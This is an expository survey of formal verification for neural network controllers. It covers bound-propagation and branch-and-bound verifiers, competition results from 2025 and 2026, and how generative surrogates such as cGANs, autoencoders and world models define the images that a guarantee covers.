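# Formal guarantees for neural controllers on clean and on perturbed inputs

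## Neural controllers, specifications and what a verifier proves

A neural controller is a neural network, alone or combined with a simple control law, that turns an observation into an action. The observation can be a few measurements, such as a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead, or a camera image with thousands of pixels. The action can be a steering angle, an acceleration or an instruction to a pilot. Training produces a network with thousands or millions of numerical weights and no readable rule. Engineers can test the network on examples, and they can also try to prove properties of it with methods first developed for ordinary programs. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a precise requirement and tries to prove that the network meets the requirement for every input in a stated set.

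For a controller that works from images, the set of inputs a proof covers may hold only clean images, the kind the camera delivers in normal operation. It may also include versions that are darker, blurred, noisy, or altered by someone who wants the controller to fail. A proof over clean images alone is a clean guarantee, and one that also covers the disturbed versions is a robust guarantee. The clean guarantee can be true of a network even when the robust guarantee is false.

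### Two controllers and two kinds of property

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is a common example of a controller that takes the state of the world directly as input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a version with 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's state, passes them through 300 neurons in six layers and produces five scores, one for each turn advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

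Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead study a controller that takes an image from the front camera of a car in a driving simulator and returns a steering value, with negative values for left. An engineer can explain what each ACAS Xu input means and give a sensible range for it, but nobody can do that for each pixel in a photograph of a road. Describing the images a controller may receive is therefore a separate research problem.

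Some requirements on a controller concern a single decision. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) gives the example that if an intruder approaches from the left, the network should turn the aircraft right. A verifier needs only the network to check this, because the requirement doesn't cover what the aircraft does afterwards.

Other requirements concern a trajectory, the sequence of states that a series of decisions produces. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes an adaptive cruise controller as a test problem. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the following car must keep a safe distance, defined as 10 plus 1.4 times its own speed, for five seconds. At the start, the gap is between 79 and 100, and the required distance is about 52. The controller acts every tenth of a second, so the requirement covers fifty decisions.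 Each acceleration changes the speed and the gap, and the network uses the new values for its next decision. This cycle is called the closed loop. Proving that the closed loop meets the requirement takes a model of the car as well as the network, and the proof must track the reachable set, meaning all the states the car could be in at each moment.

Neither kind of property alone implies the other. A car can drift off the road through many small errors, each acceptable as a single decision, and it can also recover from one bad decision.

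### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee about a single decision has this form:

for every x in X, F(x) lies in A.

F is the function the network computes with its weights fixed. X is the input region, the set of inputs the proof must cover. A is the set of acceptable outputs. Together, X and A form the specification. In an example from Parameshwaran and Wang, X is a set of images that require a left turn and A is a set of negative steering values. When A is an interval, the verifier's task amounts to finding the smallest and largest values of F over X and checking that both lie in A.

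The engineer fixes F, X and A before the verifier starts, and the resulting theorem applies only to those three. If someone retrains the network, F changes and the old proof no longer applies. The theorem does not restrict the steering value for an image outside X. A needs as much scrutiny as X, because a network that steers fully left on every gentle left-hand bend still meets the requirement "steer left".

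Nobody can write down a definition of "drives well", so A cannot be set to it, although that would be better. Albarghouthi makes the general point about functional correctness, the proof that a program computes exactly the function it should. The factorial function has a mathematical definition to check a program against, but recognising a cat does not, and people train networks for such tasks precisely because they cannot define them. Verification of neural networks therefore checks partial properties, such as a speed limit that the robot must respect or a turn that the aircraft must make.

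A verifier can return three results. "Proved" means that no input in X breaks the specification. "Refuted" means that the verifier has found a counterexample, an x in X for which F(x) lies outside A. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. "Undecided" means that the verifier ran out of time or that its method was too coarse to settle the question. The scoring at VNN-COMP, the yearly competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, gives an idea of how the field weighs these results. A correct proof or refutation earns 10 points, an undecided instance earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

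A proof also covers something different from a test score, which is the share of sampled inputs the network got right. A test score supports the statistical claim that the network will probably do about as well on future inputs drawn the same way. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, contrast this notion of risk with the safety of an individual decision, which depends on whether any point in a region around a given image changes the result. Figures from Ladner and colleagues show how far the two can diverge for a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier labelled 83.54 percent of the test images correctly. For 66.04 percent, a verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel would alter the label. A further 6.58 percent were still undecided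 after 1,000 seconds each. The remaining images, about 11 percent, count as successes in the test score even though some change within that limit makes the classifier mislabel them.

Sampling is still useful in verification because a single counterexample refutes a property. Several competition tools therefore search for counterexamples first and attempt a proof only if they find none. A failed search does not prove the property, however long it runs. SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, reports a property as proved when the extreme outputs it found by sampling and optimisation stay within the specification. Its developer concedes that such answers are unsound, and the organisers penalised the tool for two incorrect results.

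Results tables in this literature can use SAT and UNSAT in opposite senses. Many verifiers take the terms from constraint solvers, which return SAT (satisfiable) if a set of constraints has a solution and UNSAT if it has none. In the competition's file format, the constraints describe a counterexample, in which x lies in X and F(x) lies outside A, so UNSAT means that the property holds and SAT means that the network violates it. Parameshwaran and Wang instead use SAT for a specification that the controller satisfies. The words "proved" and "refuted" avoid the ambiguity.

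### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

F(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1].

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The specification is that F(x) lies in [0, 1], which can be checked by hand. When x is negative, the second term is zero and F(x) = x + 1, which rises from 0 towards 1. When x is at least 0, F(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. A realistic network has far too many linear pieces to check by hand, so verifiers work with bounds instead.

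The crudest method, interval bound propagation, pushes a range of values through the network one operation at a time. Since x lies in [−1, 1], x + 1 lies in [0, 2], and so does ReLU(x + 1). ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so the difference ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. These bounds are correct but too loose to be useful here, because they rule out neither −0.5 nor 1.5 as an output. They are loose because the method treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x. An output of −1 would require x = −1 in the first term and x = 1 in the second.

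Splitting the input region at 0 proves that F is never negative, but not that it never exceeds 1. On [−1, 0], the first term lies in [0, 1] and the second is 0, so F lies in [0, 1], as required. On [0, 1], the first term lies in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so F lies in [0, 2]. Further splitting cannot prove the upper bound on this half, because the interval method returns [1 − w, 1 + w] on any piece of width w. If the specification allowed outputs up to 1.1, ten pieces of width 0.1 would be enough. The difference is the margin, the distance between the controller's output and the nearest output that breaks the specification, which is zero here because the output is exactly at the limit.

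A verifier can fix this by carrying the expression through the network as well as its range. On [0, 1] both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so their outputs are x + 1 and x. The x cancels in the subtraction, so F is exactly 1, which proves the upper bound.

A verifier can keep the expressions even across the point where a ReLU bends. Go back to the full region [−1, 1]. The input to the first ReLU is never negative there, so ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1. The second ReLU bends at 0, and no single straight line equals it, but two lines can enclose it. The line (x + 1)/2 joins its end points and lies above it. The line αx lies below it for any slope α between 0 and 1. Because ReLU(x) enters F with a minus sign, its upper line limits F from below and its lower line limits F from above:

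F(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0

F(x) ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x ≤ 2 − α

With α = 0 the upper bound is 2, no better than the interval bound, but α = 1 lowers it to 1, which completes the proof without splitting.

### Bound propagation, branch and bound, and their cost

The same procedure works for networks of any depth. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a version of it named CROWN, whose descendants now dominate the field. The verifier first computes, for every hidden neuron, a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the number z that enters its ReLU. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes its input through. If u is at most 0, the ReLU returns zero. Such a neuron is stable and needs no approximation. An unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above it, gets a pair of lines:

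αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The verifier then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To bound the output from below, it replaces each neuron with a positive weight by that neuron's lower line and each neuron with a negative weight by its upper line. The result is a linear expression in the layer before. Repeating the step layer by layer leads to an expression in the input itself, a·x + c, which never exceeds the network's output anywhere in the input region. If that region is a box around a point x₀, reaching a distance ε to either side in every coordinate, the smallest value of the expression is

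a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) + c.

Verifiers usually build the specification into the network first, so that the claim becomes "the output is never negative". For the worked network, the procedure runs twice, once for F(x) and once for 1 − F(x). The claim holds if the smallest value is at least zero in both runs.

The slopes α are free choices, and the worked network shows how much they can affect the bounds. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) shows that lines that fit each neuron more tightly can sometimes give looser bounds on the final output, so a verifier cannot rely on choosing the tightest line for each neuron separately. A later variant, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes together by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point and the proof will still be sound.

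Bounds like these make a verifier sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved, because the lines enclose every ReLU throughout the region and the true output cannot escape them. They do not make the verifier complete, meaning able to reach a definite yes or no on every instance, given enough time. When a linear bound comes out negative, the network may violate the property or the lines may be too loose, and an incomplete verifier cannot distinguish the two. Everett (2021) points out in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that the approximations loosen as the input region grows. For a neuron whose input ranges from −r to r, the upper line passes r/2 above the ReLU at the bend, so doubling the range doubles the error there. A wider region also makes more neurons unstable.

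Branch and bound turns an incomplete verifier into a complete one. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a verifier that picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two branches, one where the neuron's input is at least 0 and another where it is negative. The neuron is linear in each branch, so its approximation error disappears. The verifier computes new bounds for both branches, closes any branch whose bound is good enough to prove the property, and splits the rest again. For the worked network with α fixed at 0, a single split of the second neuron would be enough. The process must end because the network has finitely many neurons and becomes linear on a branch once the verifier has split all the unstable ones.

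A complete verifier's search may take a very long time. With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ branches, which is more than a million for k = 20. Finding the smallest input change that flips a ReLU network's answer is an NP-complete problem, and the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2018 that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could need several hours to find that smallest change for one input to a network with 300 neurons. CROWN could compute a guaranteed lower bound on it, though not the exact value, for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

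Much of the progress since then has come from processing each branch faster. Each split adds a constraint that plain bound propagation cannot use. Wang and colleagues give the example of two inputs x and y in [−1, 1] and a neuron that receives x + y. If a split elsewhere requires x − y ≥ 0, CROWN still uses the range [−2, 2] for x + y. It may then waste time on branches that no input can reach. Older verifiers passed the extra constraints to a linear-programming solver, which handles them well but slowly. Wang and colleagues instead attach an adjustable penalty, β, to each split and optimise it together with the slopes on a graphics processor. Any non-negative β gives a sound bound. On standard image benchmarks, their method ran up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

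The verifier can also split the input region, as in the first attempt on the worked network. This suits controllers with few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs produces 32 boxes. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For images, a verifier has to split neurons instead, or someone has to describe the images in far fewer dimensions.

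### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on single decisions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track, with nine more benchmarks in an extended track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. The 2026 regular track contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods described above and settled 3,164 instances (94 percent), proving the specification in 1,982 and refuting it in 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in this track.

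One entrant, SuperSimple, was a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without branching. It settled 1,551 instances, with 544 proofs and 1,007 refutations. It refuted nearly as many instances as the winner, so nearly all of its shortfall was in proofs.

The share of settled instances varied widely between benchmarks. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on six of them in 2026.

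| Network | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing, image generator plus controller | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
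| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

ACAS Xu has become easy for verification tools. Three of them settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, whereas the first attempts took from seconds to days and sometimes never finished. The taxiing controller steers an aircraft from camera images, but its verification problem has only four inputs because an image generator sits in front of the controller. The inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. Nine tools settled all 60 instances of this problem.

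A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16, the largest network in the table, has about two thousand times as many parameters as the vision transformers, and α,β-CROWN settled every instance on it. The input region probably explains part of this, since some of the VGG16 instances let only a single pixel vary, which leaves most neurons stable. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. The benchmark designers' choice of instances affects the figures too. For the transformers, they removed every instance that a plain CROWN-like method could prove and every instance where an attack had found a counterexample, so the 77 undecided cases come from a pool of hard ones. On a new benchmark of classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness, which also includes many hard cases by design, the best tool settled 38 of 60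 instances.

Some of these answers may be wrong, because a program can implement a sound algorithm incorrectly. In the regular track, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Another tool, Agate, had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Two benchmarks are meant mainly to catch such errors. One has correct answers that are known in advance, and the other has counterexamples that its designers planted and that the usual attacks miss. On other benchmarks, an error can go unnoticed. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best tool reported 123. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all the instances with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to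 expose an unsound verifier. A longer-term aim of the competition is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding also makes some answers ambiguous. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance received both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers did not penalise any tool; their rules allow a counterexample to miss the required output by up to 0.0001.

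Trajectories are much harder to verify. The central difficulty, according to Everett, is that the network's output influences its next input, so any looseness in the bounds compounds from step to step. The networks in the corresponding competition, ARCH-COMP, are accordingly small. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools on twelve closed-loop problems, and Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe four tools on the same twelve. The cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons. A steering controller for a simple model of a car has one hidden layer of 500. A system that tells pilots to climb or descend uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20. All the controllers in the competition receive the state of the system as numbers rather than camera images.

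A single-step check can be enough to prove a property of whole trajectories. One VNN-COMP benchmark, cersyve, supplies a second network that defines a proposed set of safe states. The verifier must show that these states satisfy the safety constraints and that one step of the controlled system from any state in the set leads to another state in the set. By induction, every trajectory that starts in the set is then safe for all time. In 2026 three tools settled all twelve instances, six with a proof and six with a counterexample. The systems have two to six state variables.

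### Adversarial examples

Perturbed inputs became a separate question because of a discovery about image classifiers. Sasaki and colleagues recount that Szegedy and colleagues made barely perceptible changes to images that a well-trained network had classified correctly, and the network then misclassified them. An adversarial example is an input that the network gets wrong even though it lies within a small distance of one the network handles correctly and people would judge the two alike. For a controller, "wrong" means that the output falls outside A. Huang and colleagues note that the effect also appears in networks whose training was meant to make them smooth, and that resizing, cropping or a change of lighting in a camera image can be enough to cause it. An adversarial example for one network often causes errors in another with a different architecture and training data. A network can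 therefore perform very well on the images its designers collected and fail on others that look the same to them. A proof rules out such failures only if its input region contains the altered images.

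## What counts as a clean input region

The clean input region is the set of ordinary inputs, which an engineer has to define before adding disturbed ones. For ACAS Xu, five numerical ranges are enough. For a controller that works from a camera, researchers have had to invent ways to describe the region, and a clean guarantee covers only the inputs their description includes.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies an aircraft that steers itself down a runway using a camera on its wing. The aircraft's state is described by its crosstrack position, which is its distance from the centreline, and its heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the runway's. A range for each is easy to write down, such as 10 metres to either side and 10 degrees either way. But the controller receives an image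 of 8 by 16 pixels instead of these numbers, so its clean region would have to contain "all images in pixel space that look like a runway".

### Why bounds on pixels fail

For example, a camera with a single row of four pixels that sees one white line on dark ground can produce four clean images: 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Every pixel is white in one image and black in the others, so the tightest bounds that include all four images let each pixel range from 0 to 1. Those bounds also include an all-black row, an all-white row and a row with three white pixels. No useful specification can hold over that set, because the controller should steer left for 1000 and right for 0001, and no steering value is correct for a row of noise.

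Tight bounds around one clean image have the opposite fault of leaving out other clean images. When the line moves one pixel, from 1000 to 0100, two of the four pixels change by the full range. A box that lets each pixel of 1000 vary by less than 1 therefore excludes 0100, the closest clean image, but includes many grey rows that the camera would never produce.

Many verifiers also accept linear constraints that relate inputs to each other, such as requiring the four pixels to add up to 1. This constraint removes the black row and the white row but keeps (½, 0, 0, ½), which shows two faint lines at opposite ends. A set defined by linear constraints contains the midpoint of any two of its members, and the midpoint of two runway images is usually a double exposure.

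A box works for position and heading because the two can vary almost independently. An aircraft three metres left of the centreline can point in any direction within the range. Pixels can't vary independently, because a single edge line runs through many of them and their values change together when it shifts in the image.

Cars pose the same problem. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) considers a braking system that has to recognise "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". This phrase has no precise mathematical form, because such images also depend on the other car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) likewise finds no established method for modelling the range of images a system might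 encounter in the real world.

### Datasets, states, cameras and surrogates

*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) gives a general form for the missing definition. Let S be the set of world states that the proof should cover. An observation process g maps each state s to the set g(s) of inputs that the sensor could deliver in that state. The feasible input space is the union of these sets over all s in S. A second function gives the correct answer for each feasible input, such as the aircraft's true position. The feasible inputs and the correct answers together form the specification. Starting from states is useful because the state determines both the possible camera images and what the controller should do. Supplying g is the hard part, and researchers do it in several ways.

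The input region is easiest to define when the sensor reports the state itself, because a box of states is then already the input region. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, treat this as the special case in which the sensor is the identity map. ACAS Xu and the ARCH-COMP controllers fall into this case. For a camera-based controller, a box of states specifies where the aircraft may be but does not determine the pixels in the camera image.

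A finite dataset of recorded images removes the need for g. It also removes the need for a verifier, since anyone can run the controller on 10,000 images and check the outputs. The result is exact, but it is a test score and doesn't cover a picture taken even a centimetre to the left of a recorded position.

An exact geometric camera model computes the image from the laws of projection. In a pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at a distance from the image centre proportional to X/Z. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) applies this to an aircraft landing by camera. After changing the coordinates of the aircraft's state, the framework rewrites the pinhole camera as a ReLU network whose weights come from the geometry and not from training. It then joins this network to the landing controller and passes the result to an ordinary verifier. *Verification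 of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) also constructs a mapping from states to images that a verifier can bound, and expresses uncertainty about the observation as geometric changes to the image.

A geometric model makes clear which images the proof covers, if someone can describe the scene as simple shapes. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou et al., 2025) describes such models as limited to highly structured settings such as lane keeping and automated landing. A model that draws a runway as a few white lines also omits skid marks and shadows unless someone adds them.

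A learned surrogate replaces the geometry with a neural network trained to produce an image from a state. It can learn textures and irregularities that nobody has described, but its region then contains whatever the network produces. Cai and colleagues make this explicit by replacing the unworkable phrase about a car five metres ahead with a claim about "all images that can be produced by a specific cGAN" (a kind of image generator). A verifier can work with this claim because the generator is a fixed function with a small input box.

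### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues built their surrogate for the taxiing aircraft from simulator images. They sampled 10,000 states evenly along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with crosstrack positions up to 11 metres and heading errors up to 30 degrees on either side. They cropped each image, converted it to grayscale, shrank it to 8 by 16 pixels and shifted its brightness to an average of 0.5. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues give the original size as 200 by 360 pixels in colour, so this processing reduced each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. The controller under study takes the small images as its inputs.

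The next step was to train a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator receives a state and some random numbers and produces an image. The discriminator receives an image with its state and estimates whether the image came from the dataset or the generator. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator classifies its images as real, and they come to resemble the real images for the same state.

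The random numbers are the latent variables. The taxiing generator has two, each drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 during training, because position and heading don't fully determine the image. As the aircraft rolls forward, the centreline dashes come in and out of view while both state variables stay the same. The latent variables are meant to capture this variation.

This first generator was a convolutional network, which most verification tools at the time could not handle. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to reproduce its images. They also tried training a small network directly against the discriminator, but it suffered from mode collapse, learning only part of the variety in the data. It appeared to generate only scenes between the dashes, so a proof using it would not have covered images with a dash in view.

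The last step joins the generator G to the controller. For a state s and latent values z, the generator produces the image G(z, s). The controller network estimates the position p and heading error θ from this image, and a fixed rule converts the estimates into a steering angle of −0.74p − 0.44θ. The combined network has four inputs, the components of s and z, and takes no external image.

Katz and colleagues divided the ranges of position and heading into 128 parts each, which gives 16,384 cells about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree high. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all allowed latent values. The theorem for one cell reads:

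for every s in the cell and every z in Z, the steering angle for G(z, s) lies between φ_min and φ_max.

Z is the box of allowed latent values. Proofs about whole trajectories start from these bounds.

The images covered by such a theorem form a surface of at most four dimensions in a space of 128. A real camera image will almost never lie exactly on that surface, so Katz and colleagues measured how close the surface comes to the images they had. For each training image oᵢ, taken in state sᵢ, they computed

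dᵢ = the smallest value of ‖oᵢ − G(z, sᵢ)‖ over all allowed z,

where the bars stand for Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. This minimisation has the same form as a verification problem, so a verifier can solve it. Recall at a distance r is then the share of training images with dᵢ no greater than r. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1, although the differences usually spread over the whole picture. The network with mode collapse scored clearly worse than the one the team used, so the measure does detect missing variety.

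Recall is a limited test of coverage. It uses the generator's training images, and its value depends on the choice of r. A real image can also be close to a generated one and still lie outside the region. If the nearest generated image is half a unit away, the theorem covers that image but not the real one. A generator could also come close to every real image and still produce many images that no camera would, which recall doesn't measure.

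Katz and colleagues encountered this second fault. After the first verification runs, they found that latent values near the edge of their range often gave images with artefacts, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. The cut removed 36 percent of the latent square and, by their account, did not significantly lower recall. It was sensible, because a proof that fails on an image no camera would take reveals little about the controller. But the boundary of the clean region now depends on someone's judgement, after seeing the first results, of which generated images look wrong.

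Other surrogates have ranges just as hard to interpret. The braking generator used by Cai and colleagues has four latent variables, each limited to ±0.01. Neither 0.8 nor 0.01 corresponds to an amount of cloud or a length of shadow. Geng and colleagues trained their own cGANs for comparison on standard control tasks and kept ±0.8 because the original work had used it, although that number had come from artefacts in pictures of a runway. Researchers also have a practical incentive to choose narrow ranges, because a wider latent box gives the verifier looser bounds.

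### SEVIN: regions grouped by action

Parameshwaran and Wang define the clean region for their driving controller without using states. In their method, SEVIN, a simulator's autopilot drives a car around a track and records each camera image with the steering value. They reduce the images to 80 by 64 grayscale pixels, or 5,120 numbers, and train a variational autoencoder on them. Its encoder E compresses each image into eight latent variables, and its decoder D rebuilds the image from them. Variational training pulls the encoded images towards a chosen probability distribution, here a mixture of 16 Gaussians, so that points between the encoded images also tend to decode to plausible pictures.

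Parameshwaran and Wang then divide the steering values into ranges, such as −0.4 to −0.1 for a left turn. For each range A, they collect the latent points of the images that belong to it and keep those within two standard deviations of the group's mean. They take the convex hull C of these points, the smallest convex set that contains them all, and can enlarge it slightly to allow for edge cases. Finally, they join the decoder D to the controller F to form a network H(z) = F(D(z)) with eight inputs, and use a verifier to check whether H(z) lies in A for every z in C.

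In one dimension, a cutoff at two standard deviations excludes about 5 percent of a normal distribution. The paper's cutoff may exclude much more, because it is a Euclidean distance in the full latent space. If the standard deviation in the formula is that of each latent variable, and the eight variables vary independently with equal spread, only about 14 percent of a normal distribution lies inside the cutoff. The hull would then contain the most typical left turns and few of the others.

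Parameshwaran and Wang support the method with a theorem that verifying H over C is equivalent to verifying F over D(C), the set of all images that the decoder produces from C. This follows directly from the definition of D(C), whatever functions F and D are, because F takes the same values on those images as H takes on C. Their proof assumes that the networks are piecewise linear, but the decoder isn't, because it ends in a sigmoid, a curved function that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The theorem still holds because it doesn't need this assumption.

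A more serious problem is that the last step of the proof replaces D(C) with the set of original camera images and claims equivalence for that set too. The original images are generally not in D(C), because an autoencoder with eight latent variables loses detail. The paper could partly fix this with a separate assumption it already makes, that the controller's output on a rebuilt image differs from its output on the original by at most ε, where the target for ε is about one percent of the output. Suppose an original image x has its latent point E(x) in C, and the verifier proves the narrower claim that H stays between −0.4 + ε and −0.1 − ε. Then F(x) lies between −0.4 and −0.1, as required. Without that margin, a rebuilt image could give exactly −0.1 while the original gives −0.099, which is outside the range. However, researchers can measure the error bound only on images they already have.

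The same paper includes a lemma that every point of the hull decodes to an image that belongs with an action in A, but the proof does not establish this. It relies on each point of the hull being a weighted average of sampled points, every sampled point having an action in A, and the decoder being continuous. Continuity means that a small step in latent space changes the image only slightly, but the hull can span long distances. Suppose a single latent variable places brightly lit left turns at −1, dark left turns at 1 and right turns at 0. The hull of the left turns is the interval from −1 to 1, which contains the right turns. The autoencoder's training objective does not prevent this arrangement, because it rewards only accurate images and a well-shaped latent distribution. In the paper's plots, images with similar actions cluster together, which is encouraging, but the plots reduce eight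 dimensions to two.

The meaning of the lemma depends on how "an image belongs with an action" is defined. If it means that the controller outputs that action, the lemma is already the claim that the verifier is supposed to prove, and the refutations reported in the paper for hulls of perturbed images could not occur. If it means that the action is correct for the road shown, a false lemma makes the specification wrong. A verifier could then prove that the controller steers left over the whole hull, including on decoded pictures of a right-hand bend, and the result would count as a success.

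The source of the labels matters for the same reason. The formulas in the paper put an image in the group for A when F(x) lies in A, so the controller's own output decides the group. A controller that steers the wrong way on every bend would therefore pass at every data point, because its "left-turn images" would be pictures of right-hand bends, where it does steer left. The verifier would only be checking that the output stays in range between the data points, which tests whether the controller is consistent, not whether it drives correctly.

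In describing the data, however, Parameshwaran and Wang write that the simulator recorded the autopilot's steering with each image and that this value serves as the label. The specification is then an independent check, because it compares the controller with a separate driver. If training went well, the two rules agree on most images. They differ where the controller departs from the autopilot by enough to change the group, and a specification should catch those errors. Parameshwaran and Wang also describe drawing the hull's points at random from the latent distribution, and such points have no recorded steering. Anyone repeating the method should take the labels from the autopilot or from the geometry of the track.

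### World models with and without latent variables

More recent surrogates, called world models, are designed to avoid the arbitrary latent box. World models are networks that learn to generate what an agent would observe in an environment. Geng and colleagues use no latent variables. Their decoder g turns a state s into one grayscale image of 96 by 96 pixels, and the clean region for a set of states S is the set of images g(s) with s in S.

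The decoder's training loss has two penalties. The first is the difference between the generated and real images, with extra weight on dark pixels because the important objects in the scenes are darker than the background. The second is the difference between the controller's actions on the two images, which pushes the decoder to preserve whatever affects control. This second penalty ties the surrogate to one controller, so an engineer who retrains the controller should check the surrogate again and perhaps refit it.

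Across four simulated tasks, the squared pixel error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower than for a cGAN, and the error in the resulting action was 1.6 to 16.9 times lower. Geng and colleagues also compared the system's path when the controller used real images with its path when the controller used generated ones. For balancing a pole on a cart, they estimated a bound on the largest deviation between the two paths that should hold for 95 percent of runs. The bound was 1.472 for the cGAN, 0.111 for their decoder trained on images alone, and 0.093 with the action penalty added.

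A deterministic decoder suits these tasks because, in a simple simulation such as a swinging pendulum, each state has exactly one picture. A generator with latent variables adds variation that the real system lacks. On a road, however, the same position looks different at noon and in the evening. A deterministic decoder can show only one of these pictures, or a blend, so its clean region leaves out the rest. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the model may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

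Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but give them physical meaning. In their model, the state goes through layers that build the geometry of the scene. The latent values enter only near the end, where they rescale and shift whole channels of the picture, so they can change its appearance but have little influence on where things are. The team trains the model on images alone, without reference to the controller.

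For a car that must brake before an obstacle, their colour model has a single latent variable, the altitude of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. They collected 13,056 frames from 240 simulated drives and recorded the sun's altitude for each drive, so the network learned how altitude changes the image. An engineer can readily see that the resulting region contains the generated views at the chosen distances for every altitude of the sun, but no rain or fog. The paper's formal description of the camera lists both lighting and weather as influences on the image, but the model has no latent variable for weather.

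The table gives their measurements on held-out frames. RMSE, the root mean square error, is the typical difference per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. SSIM measures how well the structure of the picture is preserved, and identical images score 1. The two taxiing generators are from Katz and colleagues, and the braking generators are from Cai and colleagues.

| Task | Surrogate | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
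|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional generator | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small generator used in the proofs | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, smallest | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model, largest | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | Generator | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grayscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
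| Braking, colour | Generator | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

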